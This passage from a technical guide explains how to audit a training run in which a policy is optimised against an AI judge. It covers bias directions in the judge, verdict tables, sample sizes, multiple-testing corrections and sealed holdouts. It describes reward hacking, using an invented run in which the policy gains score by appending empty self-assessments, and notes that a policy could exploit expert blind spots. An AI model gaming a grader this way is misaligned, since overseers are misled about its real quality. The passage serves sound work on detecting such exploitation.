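A positive $\alpha$ made the judge score a clean response roughly as if it had the cue, and a negative $\alpha$ made it score a response with the cue roughly as if it were clean. Shifts of the same size in random directions had at most about a tenth of the effect. A direction taken from a different kind of cue had less than half the effect of the matching one but several times that of a random one, so the biases partly overlap.

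An auditor could use this to check the edits. If subtracting the direction for self-assessments lowers the judge's pass rate on late responses about as much as deleting the self-assessments did, then damage to the text probably didn't cause the drop, because subtracting the direction leaves the text unchanged. Nobody has yet tried this on a policy trained against the judge.

The activations can also help find responses worth checking. Xu and colleagues trained a simple predictor on how far each input lay along the bias directions. On three held-out benchmarks, it had an AUROC of 0.82 for predicting which responses would lose at least a point because of a cue. A language model given only the text had an AUROC of 0.63.

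The predictor was meant to detect unfairly low scores, and the steering experiments also used unfavourable cues. Exploitation depends on scores that are too high, and the favourable cues had weaker effects in this study. The activation experiments covered three open judges with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Developers who use a judge through another company's interface can't see its activations. Finding a direction also requires pairs of responses with and without a known cue, so developers can't use the method until they suspect a particular cue.

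## Combining the results into a verdict

A confirmed cue explains part of a rise in the judge's score, but better answers, a changed judge and a rubric that rewards the wrong things may also have contributed. The table shows the results to expect when only one of these explanations is true.

| Conclusion | Fixed re-scoring set | Independent measure | Judge-by-checkpoint interaction or DIF | Edit test |
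|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | No shift | Rises about as much as the judge's score | Near zero | No edit lowers the judge's score alone |
| Exploitation of one judge | No shift | Rises less, stays flat or falls | Clearly positive | Removing a feature lowers the judge's score alone |
| Errors shared by judges | No shift | Other AI judges' scores rise; an answer key or experts who check show less | Near zero against other AI judges, positive against the key or experts | Removing a feature lowers every AI judge's score |
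| Changed judge | Shifts | Need not move | Positive, but disappears when one version re-scores everything | No edit explains the rise |
| Rubric omission | No shift | Rises for experts using the rubric, not for experts without it | Near zero against experts using the rubric, positive against the others | Removing padding lowers scores only under the rubric |
| Undecided | Missing, or too small | Unreliable, or too few responses | Interval includes both zero and a gap that matters | Edits damaged the text, or no feature stood out |

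The auditor should check the re-scoring set first. If its scores have shifted, the auditor should re-score every checkpoint with one version of the judge before using the other columns.

If the independent measure is only another AI judge, an auditor can't tell real improvement from errors the two judges share, and a panel of judges doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The auditor needs an answer key or expert review to conclude that the policy really improved.

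Most real runs will match several rows. In that case, the verdict should estimate how much of the gain comes from better answers, faults in the rubric, judge errors on the new responses, and any change in the judge, with an interval for each part that the auditor can estimate. "Undecided" is also a valid verdict, but it doesn't rule out exploitation.

### How many responses an audit needs

Planning should be based on the change in the gap between the judge and the independent measure. A response's gap is 1 if only the judge passes it, −1 if only the independent measure does, and 0 if they agree. In the invented run, the gap's standard deviation was 0.45 at step 0 and 0.49 at step 400, so 0.5 is a reasonable estimate to plan with.

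Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models. Applied to the gap, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a change of $\delta$, it becomes

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{2s^2(1-r)}{\delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses per checkpoint, $s$ is the standard deviation and $r$ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' gaps on the same prompt. To detect a change of 5 points when the checkpoints answer different prompts, the auditor needs about 1,570 responses from each. If they answer the same prompts and the correlation is 0.5, about 785 are enough. The correlation could be lower, since training may introduce errors on prompts where the judge used to be right. At 0.2 the number is about 1,260.

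With only 300 prompts, the invented run can reliably detect a change of about 8 points if the correlation is 0.5, or 11 points if it is zero. That is enough to detect the 20-point change in this run, but not a 5-point change. If two experts each spend ten minutes on every response, rating the responses to 785 prompts at two checkpoints takes about 520 hours of expert time.

Sampling several responses per prompt also reduces noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score of the difference from 1.7 to 3.5. But for the same number of graded responses, adding prompts works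 at least as well, because it reduces noise from both the choice of prompts and the policy's random sampling. Extra responses make sense when prompts are scarce or grading is nearly free.

A smooth training curve can also mislead. Wang points out that when every point on the curve is measured on the same questions, the curve doesn't show the noise that comes from the choice of questions.

Related prompts aren't independent observations. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was 3.05 times as large when the calculation accounted for the grouping. An auditor who asks ten questions about each patient should therefore resample whole patients. Votes from several judges on one response aren't independent either. In up to 28% of the comparisons in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, counting each vote separately produced a significant difference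 that disappeared when each item counted once.

### Testing many criteria at many checkpoints

An auditor who tests 30 criteria at 20 checkpoints runs 600 tests. If nothing is wrong, about 30 of them will still be false positives at the 5% significance level. The auditor could easily pick three of those and give a convincing explanation for them.

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives a strict way to limit false flags. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/600, the next with 0.05/599 and so on, and flags each result until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false flag to at most 5% however the tests are related, which matters here because the checkpoints share prompts. Holm's procedure flags everything that the older Bonferroni correction does, and sometimes more, because Bonferroni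 holds every p-value to 0.05/600. In an example with ten tests, Holm's procedure raised the chance of detecting both of two moderate effects from 0.439 to 0.565. With 600 tests the advantage is small, since the threshold after 20 flags is only 0.05/580.

False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor finds the largest rank $j$ at which the $j$th smallest p-value is at most $0.05 \times j/600$, then flags that test and every test with a smaller p-value. If this produces 40 flags, about two may be false. According to NCES's *The False Discovery Rate (FDR) Procedure*, NAEP adopted the method in 1998 because corrections like Bonferroni's are too conservative for large sets of comparisons. Williams, Jones and Tukey (1999), in *Controlling error in multiple comparisons*, used NAEP data to show that the method's results also depend less on the number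 of comparisons.

The auditor can also choose a few criteria before seeing any results and compare only the first and last checkpoints. The table applies each approach to a criterion whose delta has a standard error of 0.47, as in the worked DIF example.

| Approach | Number of tests | p-value needed | Smallest delta flagged | False flags if nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 600 | 0.05 | 0.9 | About 30 |
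| Holm, first flag | 600 | 0.00008 | 1.9 | At most a 5% chance of any |
| False-discovery control, if it flags 30 | 600 | 0.0025 | 1.4 | About a 5% chance of any |
| Five criteria chosen in advance, Holm, first flag | 5 | 0.01 | 1.2 | At most a 5% chance of any |

The criterion about checking results had a delta of 3.1, so every approach flags it. The choice of approach matters for smaller effects. A short list of criteria is the most sensitive of the corrected approaches, but it can't detect a problem with a criterion that isn't on it.

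A sensible plan is to base the verdict on the short list, screen all the other criteria with false-discovery control, and test any newly flagged criteria on fresh responses. The false-discovery limit can be a lenient 10% or 20%, because a false flag only adds some grading. An audit may also need to control the opposite error, which is declaring a faulty item clean. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes that some applications may have this need.

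### When a difference is large enough to matter

A significant difference may still be too small to act on. With several thousand responses, ordinary noise in the matching variable can make a harmless criterion show a significant difference. The auditor should decide in advance how large an effect would change a decision. For DIF, the auditor should also choose the method in advance, because *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) warns that different methods can reach different conclusions about the same item.

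The right threshold depends on the decision. Developers deciding whether to release a checkpoint care most about whether its answers are better and whether it has picked up harmful habits. Developers deciding whether to keep training against the same judge need to know how much of the latest reward gain is false, so a checkpoint can be worth keeping even when the judge's reward is no longer fit for further training.

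A non-significant result doesn't show that exploitation is absent. The auditor can show that only if the whole confidence interval lies within limits set beforehand, such as 5 points either way. This takes more data than detecting a change. With 300 reused prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the interval extends 5.7 points each way, so it would exceed those limits even if the observed change were zero. With about 1,050 prompts, the interval would have an 80% chance of falling within the limits if the true change were zero.

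*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method with two further safeguards. The first compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it finds is a false alarm. The second is a set of positive controls, which are cases with a known effect that the method should detect. An auditor could compare two sets of step-0 responses for the first and add empty self-assessments to some responses for the second.

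### Keeping the audit independent

An audit becomes less useful when developers act on its results and then use the same audit to check whether they succeeded. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true expert pass rate of 60%, and developers pick the one that scores highest on 300 prompts. If half the noise is common to all the checkpoints because they share prompts, the winner's measured pass rate will be about 4 points too high on average, which is a large error compared with the 10-point gain in the invented run.

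If developers repair the judge by retraining it on the experts' verdicts, it learns to catch the flaws those experts notice. A policy trained against the repaired judge may then learn to exploit flaws the experts miss, which would narrow the gap even if the answers were no better. The gap can also narrow because the policy has learned less. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues therefore also tracked the reward under the full rubric to make sure their remedy wasn't just slowing training.

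Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to limit the statistical part of this damage. One of their methods, Thresholdout, compares a result on the working data with the same result on protected data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close, and otherwise gets a figure with added noise. They also prove a simple bound. If an audit has so far revealed only $k$ yes-or-no answers, there are at most $2^k$ possible sets of answers that the developers could have reacted to. A later test with a false-alarm rate of $\beta$ on fresh data then has a rate of at most

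$$2^k\beta$$

After five answers the multiplier is 32, so the auditor can keep the false-alarm rate at 5% by testing at the 0.16% level. Publishing exact pass rates for 20 checkpoints would reveal so much that the bound would be useless.

These guarantees cover luck in the choice of prompts but don't protect against a policy that learns the experts' blind spots, so the audit needs unused raters as well as unused prompts. Before training, someone outside the training team should set aside prompts that nobody will use for training, testing the judge or searching the logs. They should also recruit some experts who won't hear about earlier findings, because an expert who knows the auditor suspects self-assessments at the end of responses will look for them.

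The auditor can explore the working prompts freely, write down the hypotheses and thresholds, and then open the sealed reserve once to confirm them. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar division for scientific research. After developers use the reserve's results to change the run or the judge, the next audit needs a new reserve.

### The verdict on the invented run

Suppose the judge re-scores the 300 step-0 responses after training and passes 152 of them, compared with 150 before. The 95% interval for the change in pass rate runs from about −4 to +5 percentage points. These results show no sign that the judge changed, although only a record of the exact model, prompt and settings could rule out a small shift.

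The independent measure rose by 10 points, with an interval of 5 to 15. The judge's score rose by 20 points more than the independent measure, with an interval of about 12 to 28 for the excess, even without allowing for the reused prompts. The judge-by-checkpoint interaction was 0.98 logits with a standard error of about 0.18, and the criterion about checking results was in DIF class C. Deleting the closing self-assessment removed about 17 of the 20 excess points. The policy therefore both improved and exploited the judge.

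According to the experts' verdicts with and without the rubric, faults in the rubric account for 10 of the same 20 points, and the judge's mistakes in applying it account for the other 10. The self-assessment accounts for 17 points, so at least 7 of those probably come from credit that the rubric allows. Perhaps one criterion asks for a clear conclusion, in which case even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would reward the empty sentence. The developers therefore need to repair both the rubric and the judge.

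The largest uncertainty is the accuracy of the independent measure. If it wrongly passes a share FPR of deficient responses and wrongly fails a share FNR of good ones, and these rates are the same at both checkpoints, the true gain is

$$\frac{0.10}{1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}}$$

Gupta and Joshi use the same correction factor to describe how random errors weaken a training reward. If the auditor tests the experts on responses of known quality and finds that their false-positive and false-negative rates are both 5%, the true gain is 11 points. For the whole 30-point rise to be real, both rates would have to be about one third, which the test makes very unlikely. But if the experts' false-positive rate rose from 5% to 15% on the late responses, the true gain would be only about 6 points.

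On this evidence, step 400 gives better answers than step 0, and the exploitation is not a reason to discard it. The developers should, however, stop training against this judge and rubric. The auditor found the self-assessment in the same responses that produced the 17-point estimate, so a fresh estimate from the sealed reserve is needed before anyone relies on that figure. The verdict also covers only one run, and another random seed might give a different result.

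Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the judge's exact version and settings, the separate grader used for evaluation, and the judge's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also ask for a trusted score alongside the training reward, results for both the final and the best checkpoint, and variation across seeds.

The error rates would be the most informative figures in the invented run. If the independent measure is right, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 20% to 60%, while its false-negative rate fell from 20% to 7%. Its agreement with the independent measure fell from 80% to 72%, so reporting agreement alone would make the judge look only slightly worse.

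An audit report should also list the criteria and thresholds the auditor fixed in advance, the number of tests run (including those that found nothing), and each time the developers saw results before making a decision. It should state how many experts graded each response, whether they knew which checkpoint had written it, and how often they disagreed. If the auditor also releases the individual verdicts, labelled by prompt and checkpoint, others can recalculate the split using a different anchor.
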